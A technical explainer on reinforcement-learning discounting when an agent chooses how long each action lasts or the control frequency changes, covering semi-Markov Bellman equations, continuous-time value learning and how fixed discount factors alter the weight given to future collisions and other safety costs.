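# Discounting When an Agent Chooses How Long to Act: Step Length, Control Frequency and Hidden Safety Costs

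## What does it mean for an agent to choose how long to act?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to act so that it collects as much reward as possible. Most of its methods measure time by counting decisions rather than seconds. Discounting, the standard way of making distant consequences count for less, uses the same count. This works while every interval between decisions has the same length. But if a designer changes the interval, or the agent chooses how long each action lasts, a consequence the same number of seconds away can be discounted by a different amount. In a machine that can break things or hurt people, the number of decisions then affects how much weight the agent gives to future harm.

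### A robot and an obstacle

A small mobile robot moves across a floor at one metre per second towards an obstacle five metres ahead. Its controller reads the sensors and picks a command for the wheels ten times a second. The *state* is the information available to the controller at that moment (position, speed, distance to the obstacle), and the *action* is the command it picks. The *reward* is a number the designer assigns to what follows, here a small positive number for progress towards a goal and −100 for a crash. A *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions, often with some randomness. Training adjusts the policy to increase the rewards.

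Since rewards arrive one after another, the agent needs a single score for the whole stream. That score is the *return*, which *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines in the usual textbook way:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

R₁ is the reward for the step that begins now. The *per-decision discount* γ (gamma) is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Each further decision before a reward multiplies that reward's weight by γ. The *value* of a state is the return the agent can expect from there. If γ = 0.99 and the agent makes ten decisions a second, a crash five seconds away comes after fifty completed steps. Its weight is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.605, so 100 points of damage lower the return by roughly 60.

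The choice of γ can change which action looks best. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* includes a small example in which one branch of a fork gives rewards of 0, 50 and then −50. The branch is worth zero without discounting, but 50γ − 50γ² with it, which is 12.5 at γ = 0.5 and about 0.5 at γ = 0.99. The discounted value is positive because the loss comes one decision after the gain and so is discounted more.

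By a common rule of thumb, an agent with discount γ looks about 1/(1−γ) decisions ahead. This number is the sum of all the discount weights, 1 + γ + γ² + …, so γ = 0.99 gives 100 decisions. A reward 100 decisions away still has a weight of about 0.37, and more than a third of the total weight lies beyond that point. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* calls 1/(1−γ) the quasi-horizon and also gives a stricter measure, the point beyond which only half of the total weight remains. For γ = 0.99, that point is 69 decisions away. For γ = 0.95, the two measures give 20 and about 14 decisions.

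Multiplying the number of decisions by the length of a step gives the time they cover. The robot's 100 decisions, at a tenth of a second each, cover ten seconds. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), on an agent that plays a video game, uses the same conversion. One step lasts 0.133 seconds of game time, and a γ of 0.9993 corresponds to a horizon of 180 seconds. The conversion works only if every step has the same known length. If the robot can hold one command for a tenth of a second and the next for a full second, 100 decisions could cover anywhere from ten seconds to a hundred.

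### Simulator steps, decision steps and seconds

Robots mostly learn in simulation, where the simulator advances the physics by a short *physics step* before recomputing forces and contacts. This is usually much shorter than the *decision step*, the interval from one choice of action to the next. In *SILO* (2026), which uses a cable-routing robot, the physics step is 1/240 of a second and the agent decides every 1/60 of a second, so there are four physics steps per decision. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) shows that the two can be set independently. Its four simulated robots all decide fifty times a second, but three use physics steps of 0.005 seconds, four to a decision, and the fourth uses steps of 0.002 seconds, ten to a decision. If the decision step stays the same, a shorter physics step makes the simulation more stable without changing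 the agent's discounting.

The *duration* of a decision step, written τ, is its length in physical time, which here means the seconds that pass in the robot's world, while it can move and hit something. In simulation, these seconds can differ from wall-clock time. In the reference set-up of *Labference* (2026), a benchmark for laboratory robots, the simulated physics pauses while the controlling model computes its next move, whereas a real robot keeps moving while its computer works.

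The robot usually holds its last command constant during a decision step. If it is moving at one metre per second, it travels ten centimetres before it can react to anything new when the step lasts a tenth of a second, and a full metre when the step lasts a second.

### Ways of choosing a duration

In the oldest arrangement, the designer makes the agent repeat every action a fixed number of times, so the agent doesn't choose how long to act. This is standard for agents that play Atari video games, where choosing an action on every frame would waste computation.

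A first relaxation lets the agent choose how many times to repeat an action. *Learning to Repeat* (Sharma, Lakshminarayanan and Ravindran, 2017) introduced FiGAR (Fine Grained Action Repetition), which trains one policy to choose the action and another to choose how many time steps to repeat it. With 10 actions and 30 repeat counts, the separate policies need 40 outputs in total, whereas a joint choice would need 300. However, the repeat count depends only on the state, not on the action the first policy has just picked. *TempoRL* (Biedenkapp, Rajan and colleagues, 2021) removes that limitation by choosing the action first and then a "skip" length suited to it. Both systems discount by the number of underlying time steps a repeated action takes, rather than treating the whole repeat as one step. Sharma and colleagues point out that this turns the problem into a semi-Markov decision process,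 in which the time between decisions can vary.

Other systems choose a real-valued duration instead of repeating an action for a whole number of base steps. *Model-Free Learning for Continuous Timing as an Action*, from 2021, adds a separate network that takes the state and the chosen action and outputs a duration. Its experiments compare discrete menus of durations with several continuous distributions. Some of the continuous distributions had clear advantages over the menus, but others got stuck in poor solutions.

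In *Deployable Reinforcement Learning with Variable Control Rate*, Wang and Beltrame (2024) present the soft elastic actor-critic (SEAC), which makes duration part of the action. They test it in a setting similar to the robot example above, where a simulated 20-kilogram agent has to reach a goal on a two-by-two-metre map without hitting an obstacle. An action such as (0.2, 50, −70) means a push of 50 newtons along one axis and −70 along the other for 0.2 seconds. Durations range from 0.01 to 1 second. Wang and Beltrame believe SEAC is the first algorithm to output an action and its duration together, which is hard to reconcile with the 2021 work. They keep the loss functions of the underlying algorithm, soft actor-critic, unmodified and set γ to 0.99. This implies that SEAC applies one discount factor of 0.99 per decision, whether the action lasts 0.01 seconds or 1 second.

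In current robotics, many policies instead predict a *chunk*, a planned sequence of actions, and carry out part of it before observing again. *PACE* (2026) separates the prediction horizon (how many actions the plan contains) from the execution horizon (how many of them the robot carries out before it replans). According to *Commit While Futures Agree* (2026), most such policies still fix the execution horizon in advance, while newer ones adapt it to the situation. *Dynamic Execution Horizon Prediction for Chunk-based Robot Policies* (Zhao, Bogdanovic and colleagues, 2026) trains a small add-on network to choose the execution horizon. The network learned to run long stretches of the plan in free motion and short ones during fine alignment. Unlike a held command, a chunk can contain different actions, but the robot still plans them all before it sees what happens next.

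### Why designers want it

The simplest reason to let an agent choose how long to act is to reduce the number of decisions it makes. Wang and Beltrame argue that a fixed-rate controller must always run at the rate its most demanding moment requires. A car needs few corrections on an empty straight road and many in a tight passage, but a fixed-rate controller computes equally often in both. Each decision also requires a round of sensor readings and commands, which matters when they travel over a network. In their tests, SEAC made about 25% fewer decisions than soft actor-critic running at a fixed five decisions per second. This figure warrants some caution because the simulation is simple, the plots show the best of six runs per algorithm, and the objective for the fixed-rate algorithms did not penalize extra decisions.

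Outside robotics, just making a decision can be expensive. *When to Sense and Control?* (Treven, Sukhija et al., 2024) gives greenhouse control and medical treatment as examples where each measurement or change of action takes manual work. *Timing as an Action* (Zhou, Huang et al., 2024) models a doctor who prescribes a drug and sets the date of the next appointment. Each visit has a fixed cost, and between visits the doctor cannot see the patient's condition or the drug's effect.

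Longer actions also make learning easier. In a grid world from *Towards TempoRL* (Biedenkapp, Rajan and colleagues, 2020), the shortest safe route around a cliff takes 16 steps but only three decisions: up three times, right ten times, down three times. An agent that decides at every step has to get all 16 right. TempoRL could hold an action for at most seven steps, so it needed four decisions. It learned to reach the goal every time, and did so about 12 times faster than ordinary step-by-step learning.

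Part of the gain comes from exploration, in which an agent tries random actions to discover what works. Ten random steering commands in one second largely cancel each other, while one random command held for the full second moves the robot somewhere new. Łyskawa and Wawrzyński (2023) quantify this effect in *Actor-Critic with variable time discretization via sustained actions*. If the motion responds roughly linearly to the command, the variance of the robot's position under n independent commands is only 1/n of the variance under a single held command. Their algorithm uses long actions only as a training aid, shortening them until the agent decides at every time step, because fine control allows a better final policy.

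The last motive is to react quickly where the task needs it and decide less often elsewhere. In the *PACE* experiments, no fixed execution horizon was a reliable default across tasks, and running more of the plan sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. The trajectories that Wang and Beltrame plot show the pattern designers hope for, with one or two long pushes to get up to speed and then short steps for steering and the final approach.

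An agent that freely chooses how long to act can also choose actions that are too short or too long. Ni and Jang, in *Continuous Control on Time*, warn that an unconstrained agent may learn to take infinitesimally short actions, and they propose a lower limit on the average duration. Wang and Beltrame worry that an agent may finish its task in a single step lasting a year, so they penalize elapsed time. Whether an agent tends toward short or long actions depends on its reward and discount.

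### What counts as a safety cost

A *safety cost* is a number that represents harm or exposure to danger that the designer wants the agent to avoid. The designer can include it in the return as negative reward, like the robot's −100, or track it separately with its own limit. In either case, it can relate to time in different ways.

A *cost rate* is the cost that accumulates per second. If the robot incurs a cost of 3 points for every second it spends within half a metre of the obstacle, two seconds there add 6 points before discounting, however many decisions the robot makes in that time.

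A *dated harm* happens at a particular physical moment, and its size doesn't depend on when the agent last made a decision. For example, the crash does the same damage whether the controller made its last decision a tenth of a second or a full second before it.

A *penalty recorded at a decision* depends on when the software checks for danger. Suppose it checks the distance once per decision and subtracts 0.3 points whenever the robot is too close. At ten decisions a second, two seconds near the obstacle produce 20 penalties, again totaling 6 points. At one decision a second, the same two seconds produce two penalties, totaling 0.6 points. Software makes this form easy to adopt without noticing. In *dm_control* (2020), a widely used toolkit for simulated control tasks, the environment computes the reward once, at the end of each control step. The toolkit also lets designers catch brief events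 within a step, such as a button press, but they have to write code that runs at every physics step.

One reward function can combine all of these. SEAC's function subtracts 100 for hitting the obstacle, 1 for every second elapsed and 1 for the computing energy of every decision. Only the first is a safety cost, but the other two also affect how long the agent chooses to act.

The robot, five metres from the obstacle, may reach it in fifty short decisions or five long ones. Either way, a collision would happen at the same second and do the same damage. Does the agent's choice of duration change how much that harm counts?

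## How is value defined in continuous time, and when does step length not matter?

If the designer measures the discount in seconds and counts reward and cost over the whole of every step, a crash at a given second lowers the return by the same amount whether the robot gets there in fifty short steps or five long ones. The proof takes a few lines and starts from a definition of value that does not involve steps.

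### A return without steps

Let r(t) be the reward rate at time t, in points per second, with costs as negative reward. The continuous-time return replaces the sum over decisions with an integral over time:

G = ∫₀^∞ exp(−ρt) r(t) dt

The *discount rate* ρ (rho) is measured per second. At ρ = 0.2, a reward one second away has a weight of about 0.82, and a reward five seconds away about 0.37. The weights add up to 1/ρ, here five seconds. This is the counterpart of the 1/(1−γ) horizon, but in seconds rather than steps. V(x) is the value of state x.

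If every step has the same known length τ, the per-step discount factor γ and the continuous discount rate ρ convert into each other through γ = exp(−ρτ). The robot with γ = 0.99 and ten decisions a second has a discount rate of about 0.1 per second. To keep that rate while deciding once a second, it would need a γ of about 0.904. *Reinforcement Learning In Continuous Time and Space* (Doya, 2000) used this match to compare continuous algorithms, with a discount rate of 1 per second, against a conventional one with γ = 0.98 and steps of 0.02 seconds.

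A cost rate enters r(t) directly. A harm at a specific moment enters as a spike, and the integral multiplies its size by the discount weight at that moment. At ρ = 0.2, a 100-point crash five seconds away therefore lowers the return by 36.8 points. A penalty recorded at a decision is harder to include because the designer must first decide what rate or timed event it represents. In Doya's experiments, for example, a trial ended with a reward rate of −1 for one second when the simulated pendulum spun too far round. At his discount rate, that failure is worth −0.63 at the moment it happens, whatever the step length.

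### Dividing the return into steps

Suppose the agent is in state x, picks an action u and holds it for τ seconds. The return splits into what happens before τ and what happens after it. In the second part, every weight contains the factor exp(−ρτ), and what remains once that factor comes out is simply the return from x(τ), the state at the end of the step. If the agent follows its policy from there on, the total is

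Q(x, u, τ) = ∫₀^τ exp(−ρt) r(t) dt + exp(−ρτ) V(x(τ))

This is the Bellman equation of a semi-Markov decision process. The ordinary Bellman equation has the same two parts, a reward for the step and a discounted value for the next state, but its discount does not depend on how long the step lasted. When the outcome is partly random, the right-hand side becomes an expectation.

Bradtke and Duff turned this equation into learning algorithms in *Reinforcement Learning Methods for Continuous-Time Markov Decision Problems* (1994). In their model the reward rate r stays constant until the next change of state, so the integral over τ seconds equals r(1 − exp(−ρτ))/ρ. Their version of Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action in each state, uses that expression for the reward and multiplies the next value by exp(−ρτ). They tested it on customers arriving at random at two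 queues, with a penalty per unit of time for everyone in the system. They trained for 150,000 updates and called convergence "rather slow". The agent in this problem doesn't choose τ, because it has to wait for the next arrival. If it did, the equation would be the same, but the duration would be part of the action.

The proof of step invariance follows from the same split. Take one physical trajectory and let the decisions fall at times t₀ = 0, t₁, t₂ and so on, with any spacing. Write τₖ for the duration of step k, and Rₖ for its reward, integrated over the step and discounted back to the step's own start. Before step k begins, the agent has applied one factor exp(−ρτ) for each earlier step. The durations add up to tₖ, so the product of these factors is exp(−ρtₖ). Now let Vₖ be the return that remains on this trajectory from tₖ onwards. The split gives, for every step,

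exp(−ρtₖ) Rₖ = exp(−ρtₖ) Vₖ − exp(−ρtₖ₊₁) Vₖ₊₁

In the sum over steps, each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. After N steps the sum is V₀ − exp(−ρt_N) V_N. If the reward rate is bounded, the last term goes to zero as t_N grows, and the total is V₀, the original integral, which does not depend on the decision times.

A state with a constant cost rate of 1 point per second makes a simple check. At ρ = 0.2 its value is −1/0.2 = −5. Different step lengths divide those five points differently:

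| Step length | Cost within the step | Discounted cost after it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.099 | 4.901 | 5 |
| 1 s | 0.906 | 4.094 | 5 |
| 5 s | 3.161 | 1.839 | 5 |

The longer step discounts the later cost more heavily, but it also contains more cost, and the two effects cancel exactly.

The argument depends on two conditions:

- The designer integrates reward and cost over the physical duration of the step, with discounting inside the step.
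- The discount from one step to the next is exp(−ρτ), scaled by the time that has elapsed.

Discounting inside the step is easy to overlook. Suppose the robot takes two-second steps and crashes at five seconds, halfway through the third. The correct weight is exp(−0.4) × exp(−0.4) × exp(−0.2), which is again 0.368. Software that records the crash at the end of the step would use exp(−1.2), which lowers the discounted cost of the crash from 36.8 points to 30.1. A common shortcut multiplies a cost rate by the step's duration without discounting inside the step. In the constant-cost example, this makes almost no difference for a 0.1-second step (0.100 points instead of 0.099), but it gives 5 points instead of 3.16 for a five-second step.

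Bhabak and Saha (2021), in *Risk-Sensitive Semi-Markov Decision Problems with Discounted Cost and General Utilities*, write the total discounted cost as the same sum over steps. They study a decision maker who cares about the spread of possible costs as well as the average, for instance one who gives extra weight to a rare large loss. The identity holds for each individual history, before any averaging, so step length does not affect these risk-sensitive measures either. For their proof, they must also rule out steps that shrink so fast that infinitely many fit into a finite time, because the sum would then omit all later costs. They do this by assuming that, in any state and under any action, a step has at least a fixed positive chance of exceeding some minimum length. Ni and Jang's lower limit on the average duration rules out the same problem.

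Step invariance applies to a given physical trajectory. An agent may still do better or worse with long steps than with short ones, because an agent that commits to an action for five seconds may end up on a different trajectory from one that can switch actions sooner.

### The Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation

The agent's loss from committing to an action is easiest to see when the step shrinks towards zero. Let f(x, u) be the velocity of the state x, meaning how fast each of its components changes under action u. For the robot, one component of f is its speed across the floor. Let ∇V be the gradient of the value V, which lists the slope of V in each component of the state. Then ∇V·f is the rate at which value changes because the state is moving.

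Doya's derivation starts from the optimal value, which satisfies the semi-Markov equation with the best possible action on the right. For a very short step τ, the reward is about rτ, the discount about 1 − ρτ, and the next value about V + ∇V·f τ. Multiplying out and dropping terms in τ² gives

V ≈ max over u of [rτ + V + ∇V·f τ − ρVτ]

The V on the left cancels the one in the bracket. Dividing by τ and letting τ go to zero leaves the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation:

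ρV = max over u of [r + ∇V·f]

In an investor's terms, the interest on the value (ρV) equals the income from the best available action (r) plus the rise in value that the action causes (∇V·f). The equation contains no step length, but a program that solves it numerically still has to use finite steps. Doya shows that one standard way of approximating the equation with finite steps reproduces ordinary temporal-difference learning, with a discount factor of γ = 1 − ρΔt for a step of length Δt. This method adjusts each value estimate towards the reward that followed plus the discounted next estimate. Because γ is determined by ρ and the step length, a designer who changes the step has to change γ too.

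Doya tested his algorithms on swinging up a pendulum with a motor too weak to lift it directly. The conventional algorithm needed about five times as many trials as the comparable continuous one. Both used the same time step, and Doya attributes the gap to the continuous algorithm representing space with smooth overlapping functions instead of a grid of boxes. The result is therefore weak evidence for the benefits of continuous time.

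### The value of holding on a little longer

Now go back to an agent that can choose τ, and ask how Q changes if it holds the action slightly longer. Differentiating the semi-Markov equation with respect to τ produces three terms. The reward integral gains exp(−ρτ) r. The next value changes as the state moves, which adds exp(−ρτ) ∇V·f. The discount on it also shrinks, which adds −ρ exp(−ρτ) V. Together:

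dQ/dτ = exp(−ρτ) [r + ∇V·f − ρV]

with everything in the bracket taken at the end of the step. The bracket is the *advantage rate*, the gain or loss per second from applying this action instead of following the policy. Its sign depends on which value function V is.

If V is the optimal value, the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation settles the matter. The largest that r + ∇V·f can be is ρV, so the advantage rate is at most zero, and it is zero only for an optimal action. Holding on never improves the return. It costs nothing for as long as the held action is still the best one, and it starts to cost something when a better one becomes available. Adding up the derivative from zero to τ gives the total loss:

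Q(x, u, τ) − V(x) = ∫₀^τ exp(−ρt) A(x(t), u) dt

where A is the advantage rate. Suppose the held action is optimal for two seconds and then has an advantage rate of −0.5 points per second. At ρ = 0.2, holding it for four seconds instead of two loses about 0.55 points. With exact values and correct accounting, then, the agent has no reason of its own to prefer long steps. At best it is indifferent. A fixed cost per decision, like the doctor's visits in the first section, breaks that tie in favour of the longer step.

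In the constant-cost state, r is −1 and V is −5 everywhere, so its gradient is zero. The bracket is −1 + 0 − 0.2 × (−5) = 0. Waiting postpones the remaining loss of 5 points, which is worth 0.2 × 5 = 1 point per second, but the agent also loses 1 point per second while it waits. If a calculation included the full benefit of postponement but only part of the loss during the wait, waiting would wrongly appear to be a net gain.

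The bracket can be positive, however, if V is the value of a suboptimal policy or a learned estimate with errors. If the policy would swerve for no reason at the next decision, holding the current course for longer is better, and a positive derivative is correct. But an error in the estimate can also make the derivative positive, and an agent that trains its duration on the derivative cannot distinguish the two cases. Because of the −ρV term, the bracket depends on the overall level of V as well as its slope. This term vanishes when a designer stops the gradient through the discount.

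The derivative can also fail to register a crash. Suppose the robot is driving at the obstacle five metres away and needs the last metre to stop, so that no command can prevent the crash once it is closer than that. Leaving aside the rewards for progress, Q is zero if the robot holds its course for up to four seconds, because it can still brake. If it holds on for any longer, Q is −36.8. The derivative is zero before the four-second mark. It is also zero afterwards, because holding on longer discounts the later value more but brings the crash closer, and the two effects cancel exactly. The entire loss is in the jump at four seconds, where V has no derivative. A learned estimate usually smooths such a jump into a ramp, which restores a slope but puts part of the drop in the wrong place. Doya notes that the fixed smooth functions he used cannot represent steep cliffs in the value.

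### What noise changes

So far the state has moved predictably. The usual model of a noisy system adds Brownian motion, a continuous random jitter whose typical size grows with the square root of time. The state then follows

dX = b(X, u) dt + σ(X, u) dW

where the drift b takes the place of f, dW is the jitter and σ sets its strength. Mathematicians call such a process a diffusion. The Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation acquires a term for the curvature of the value. With a one-dimensional state it reads

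ρV = max over u of [r + V′b + ½σ²V″]

where V′ and V″ are the first and second derivatives. The new term arises because random pushes in opposite directions don't cancel if the value falls faster on one side than it rises on the other. Close to the edge of a table, equal pushes to the left and right lower the value on average. Doya's own simulations included some noise and left this term out. They worked anyway, which he puts down tentatively to the noise being small and to his smooth functions.

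The step-invariance proof needs no change when there is noise, because it holds for each trajectory and therefore for the average over all of them. The duration derivative also keeps its form, with the curvature term inside the bracket and an average over the states in which the step might end. However, holding an action now loses no value only if that action stays optimal in practically every state the noise could lead to. This is rare, so a long step almost always loses some value.

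Exploration also adds noise. Wang, Zariphopoulou and Zhou (2018), in *Exploration versus exploitation in reinforcement learning*, treated it as a problem in stochastic control, the mathematics of steering noisy systems. Their agent chooses a probability distribution over actions at each moment and receives a bonus for its entropy, a measure of how random the choice is. When the dynamics are linear and the reward quadratic, the best distribution is a bell curve. They also found that a more random environment calls for less deliberate exploration, because the randomness already exposes the agent to more. The bonus accumulates over time like any other reward rate, so it satisfies the first condition for step invariance. Ordinary soft actor-critic adds its entropy bonus once per decision. SEAC keeps those loss functions, so it would give a larger bonus per second to an agent that takes short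 steps.

### Learning the value from noisy data

An agent that doesn't know b and σ has to learn V from experience. One approach is to minimise the error in the Bellman equation. For one step, this *temporal-difference error* is the reward received, plus the discounted value estimate for the next state, minus the estimate for the current state. Without noise, the error is zero when the estimate is right, and minimising its square works in principle.

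Jia and Zhou (2021), in *Policy Evaluation and Temporal-Difference Learning in Continuous Time and Space*, showed why minimising the squared temporal-difference error fails under diffusion. A mistake in V contributes an amount to the error proportional to the step length Δt, while random motion contributes an amount proportional to √Δt. If both contributions are 1 for a one-second step, they are 0.01 and 0.1 for a step of a hundredth of a second. After squaring, 99% of the total is noise. The agent can't reduce the random motion, so minimising the square leads it to choose a value function that reacts less to that motion.

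Their simplest example is a pure Brownian motion running from time 0 to time 1, where the task is to predict the final position. The best prediction at any time is the current position x. The learner chose among functions of the form [θ(1−t) + 1]x, which is correct at θ = 0. Starting from θ = −1 with steps of 0.01, it settled at θ = −1.5. This matches the calculation, in which the expected sum of squared errors is proportional to θ²/3 + θ + 1. That expression is smallest at θ = −1.5, where it equals 0.25, compared with 1 at the correct answer. With θ = −1.5, the factor in front of x is negative for the first third of the run, so the prediction has the wrong sign. Finer time steps don't help, because the wrong answer is the limit as the steps shrink.

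The remedy starts from what the agent has collected so far plus the discounted value of what is left:

M(t) = ∫₀^t exp(−ρs) r(s) ds + exp(−ρt) V(X(t))

Without noise, M stays constant along the trajectory, which is the telescoping identity again. With noise, M fluctuates, but its expected future value always equals its present value. A process with this property is called a *martingale*, and the standard example is a gambler's wealth in a fair game. Jia and Zhou, whose main case has a fixed end time and no discount, also proved the converse, that a continuous function must be the true value function if it has the right value at the end and makes M a martingale. This test doesn't depend on the time between the agent's decisions.

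They derived two kinds of algorithm from it. One minimises the squared difference between M at each moment and its final level, which means comparing every prediction with what happened. It gave the correct answer in the Brownian example, but the agent has to wait for the end of the trajectory. The other requires the changes in M to be uncorrelated with anything the agent knew beforehand. In practice the designer picks a few *test functions* of the past and requires the product of each with the changes in M to average zero.

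This second kind includes much of ordinary reinforcement learning, so the negative result has limited scope. It applies to methods that reduce the squared error by adjusting both the current estimate and the next one. Standard temporal-difference learning adjusts only the current estimate and treats the next one as fixed, which Jia and Zhou show is a way of solving the uncorrelatedness conditions. In the Brownian example, it corresponds to the test function (1−t)x, and the condition becomes −θ/6 = 0, which gives the correct answer, θ = 0. Noise still makes each error unreliable at short steps, so learning needs more data to average it out.

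Evaluating a policy is only half of the task, since the agent also has to compare actions. Jia and Zhou took this up in *q-Learning in Continuous Time* (2022). Ordinary Q-values become useless here because, as the step shrinks, those of all actions converge to V. They therefore learn

q(x, u) = limit as τ → 0 of [Q(x, u, τ) − V(x)] / τ

which is the duration derivative at τ = 0, in other words the advantage rate. To learn it, they subtract q from r in the definition of M and again require a martingale. The subtraction removes what each action gained or lost relative to the policy, so the condition holds for data that the agent collected while acting differently. The ability to learn from such *off-policy* data matters in robotics, where every trial costs time.

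### Work from 2025 and 2026

These methods use random policies, which in continuous time would have to draw a fresh action at every instant. Cheng, Guo and Zhang (2025), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Time and State*, argue that this produces jerky control and noisy learning, and instead use a policy that maps each state to a single action. They proved that the gradient of its value is an integral over time of the discounted slope of the advantage rate with respect to the action, multiplied by how the policy's parameters shift that action. This is a *pathwise gradient*, meaning that the algorithm differentiates through the chosen action. To estimate it, the agent only has to try actions close to the one the policy would choose. In their experiments, the resulting algorithm, CT-DDPG, learned faster and more stably than earlier random-policy methods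 across different step lengths and noise levels. Their gradient covers only the choice of action, so a policy that also chose the duration τ would need the duration derivative as well, which depends on the level of V.

*Decoupled Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning via Hamiltonian Flow* (Nguyen, 2026) addresses a practical problem with the martingale methods, which have to fit V and q together and depend heavily on the choice of test functions. It instead alternates between estimating q and updating V. With V fixed, it estimates q from short transitions as the discounted change in value divided by the elapsed time, plus the reward rate. It then corrects V by adding a small multiple, h, of the *Hamiltonian*, which in the simplest version is the largest advantage rate available in each state. By the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation, the Hamiltonian is zero at the optimal value, so the updates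 stop there. Here h is a setting of the algorithm, unrelated to how long the agent holds an action.

Nguyen proved that an idealised version converges. The error that remains after many updates is roughly proportional to √h/ρ for small h, and the initial error decays at a speed proportional to ρ. A smaller ρ, which gives more weight to the distant future, therefore weakens both guarantees. As a shortcut, the practical version stores V + q in a single network. This fits poorly with the theory because V is in points and q is in points per second, so the sum depends on whether the programmer measures time in seconds or minutes.

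His tests are more relevant to variable durations than most, because step length varies within each run. For a simulated running robot, steps ranged from about a fifth of the normal length to three times the normal length. Over 12 random seeds per task, his main algorithm did better overall than four standard discrete-time methods. The earlier continuous-time methods did worse than the standard ones, even though irregular steps ought to have suited them, so a sound theory of elapsed time evidently doesn't guarantee a good learner. The evidence that the new method is better comes from one author's comparison, and he set the durations at random. An agent that chose its own durations could exploit errors in V in ways that this test would not reveal.

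Other recent work replaces smooth jitter with sudden events, which are closer to what concerns safety engineers. *Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning for Controlled Hawkes Jump-Diffusions* (2026) extends the advantage rate and its martingale test to systems where each jump makes further jumps more likely, as one failure can set off others. Zhang, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Policy Evaluation and Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Markov Regime-Switching Systems*, consider an environment that switches between a few regimes, each with its own dynamics and rewards. The agent doesn't need to know how often switches happen, since each one appears in the data as a jump in value. But their method for improving the policy assumes that the agent's actions don't affect the switching, which would be false for a robot that is more likely to break down the faster it drives.

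## What changes when the control frequency changes and the discount factor does not?

Suppose the designer raises the robot's control frequency from 20 decisions a second to 200 but leaves γ at 0.99. The agent still looks about 100 decisions ahead, but these now cover half a second instead of five seconds. A collision two seconds away was previously 40 decisions away, with a weight of 0.99⁴⁰, or 0.67. It is now 400 decisions away, with a weight of about 0.02. The crash does the same damage as before, but a 100-point penalty for it now lowers the return by less than 2 points instead of 67.

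Later rewards shrink too, so the change matters most when a gain comes early and the harm comes late. Suppose the robot can cut a corner, which earns 10 points at once and may cause a crash two seconds later. At 20 decisions a second, cutting the corner is worthwhile only if the probability of a crash is below about 15%, but at 200 it is worthwhile even if the crash is certain.

For a harm at a fixed moment, a constant γ therefore makes short steps dangerous. Longer steps discount the harm less, so at two decisions a second the same collision would have a weight of 0.96. This is the opposite of the common claim that longer steps discount cost away.

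Designers can make this mistake without changing the control frequency themselves, because standard test problems use different step lengths. Park, Kim and Kim (2021) report in *Time Discretization-Invariant Safe Action Repetition for Policy Gradient Methods* that tasks in MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator, range from 0.008 seconds per decision for a hopping robot to 0.05 seconds for a double pendulum. An agent with γ = 0.99 looks 0.8 seconds ahead in the hopping task and five seconds ahead in the pendulum task.

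### Converting the discount

To keep the discount rate ρ fixed when the step changes from τ to τ′, the designer needs

γ′ = γ^(τ′/τ)

For the faster robot, this gives 0.99^0.1, or about 0.9990. After 400 decisions the weight of the collision is again 0.67.

Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, show that as the step length τ shrinks, the effective physical horizon, τ/(1−γ), goes to zero if γ stays the same, but approaches a fixed number of seconds if the designer converts γ to match the step. They used a discount of 0.8 per second, which gives a horizon of about 4.5 seconds. That horizon covers about 90 decisions at their longest step, 0.05 seconds, and almost 9,000 at their shortest, 0.0005 seconds.

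Rewards also depend on the step length. A reward rate must be multiplied by the length of the step, but the reward or penalty for a single event, such as a crash, must stay the same. *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), which trains controllers against an adversary, shows how scaling a one-time reward can distort a comparison. The trained policies worked about equally well at different step lengths, but longer steps scored slightly higher because the researchers had made the reward at the end of each run proportional to the step length. A designer who scaled the robot's crash penalty this way would subtract 5 points for a crash at 20 decisions a second and half a point at 200.

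### A detonation engine with a fixed horizon

In *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine*, Holme, Rabault and colleagues (2026) had to choose γ for a system whose processes run at very different speeds. In this type of engine, combustion waves travel around a ring-shaped chamber. The agent adjusts the fuel-injection pressure to move a simulated engine from one stable number of waves to another. A wave circles the chamber in about 3.7 of the model's time units, while a change in the number of waves takes tens of units. In a laboratory engine, one unit would be roughly 49 millionths of a second.

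The researchers trained agents with six different intervals between decisions, from 0.25 to 8 time units. A constant γ would have made the longest horizon 32 times the shortest. They instead set

γ = 1 − Δt/T

where Δt is the interval and T, the horizon they wanted, is 10 time units. They report that this trained better than a constant γ, but give no figures for the comparison.

Their formula is a straight-line approximation to exp(−Δt/T), and the two agree only when the interval is short. At 0.25 units both give about 0.975, but at 8 units the formula gives 0.2 and the exponential gives 0.45. The formula keeps Δt/(1−γ) at exactly 10, so the total weight of the future is the same at every interval, but the weight of a particular event still changes. A failure 16 units ahead has a weight of about 0.20 at the shortest interval and 0.04 at the longest. The exponential conversion is therefore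 better for a safety engineer who cares about harms at particular times.

Even with the horizon fixed, the interval had a large effect on the results. In one design, a single agent controlled 16 fixed segments of the chamber. It made 71% of the requested transitions at the shortest interval and 64% at the next, but only 8% at an interval of 1 and almost none at longer intervals, because the waves moved past the segments too quickly. When the injection pattern moved with the waves, the success rate ranged from 73% to 100% across all six intervals.

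Short intervals had a drawback too. With a horizon of 10 units and a decision every 0.25 units, an agent has to work out which of 40 decisions led to a good result, and Holme and colleagues expect this to make learning harder. Their experiment can't fully separate this effect from a lack of experience, because every agent trained for 800,000 decisions, which gave the longest interval 32 times as much simulated time as the shortest. The travelling design was still improving at the shortest interval when training stopped.

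Holme and colleagues also ran into a problem that no choice of γ would have fixed. Under early versions of the reward, some policies produced regular waves at the end of each action and irregular ones in between. In response, the researchers then scored stability over the whole interval.

### Why the values of actions run together

Converting γ restores the horizon, but the Q-values of all actions still converge to V as the step shrinks. If a step lasts five milliseconds, a poor action does very little damage before the agent can correct it. Baird described this convergence in 1994, and Tallec and colleagues proved it in 2019. The problem led Jia and Zhou to learn the advantage rate instead of Q-values.

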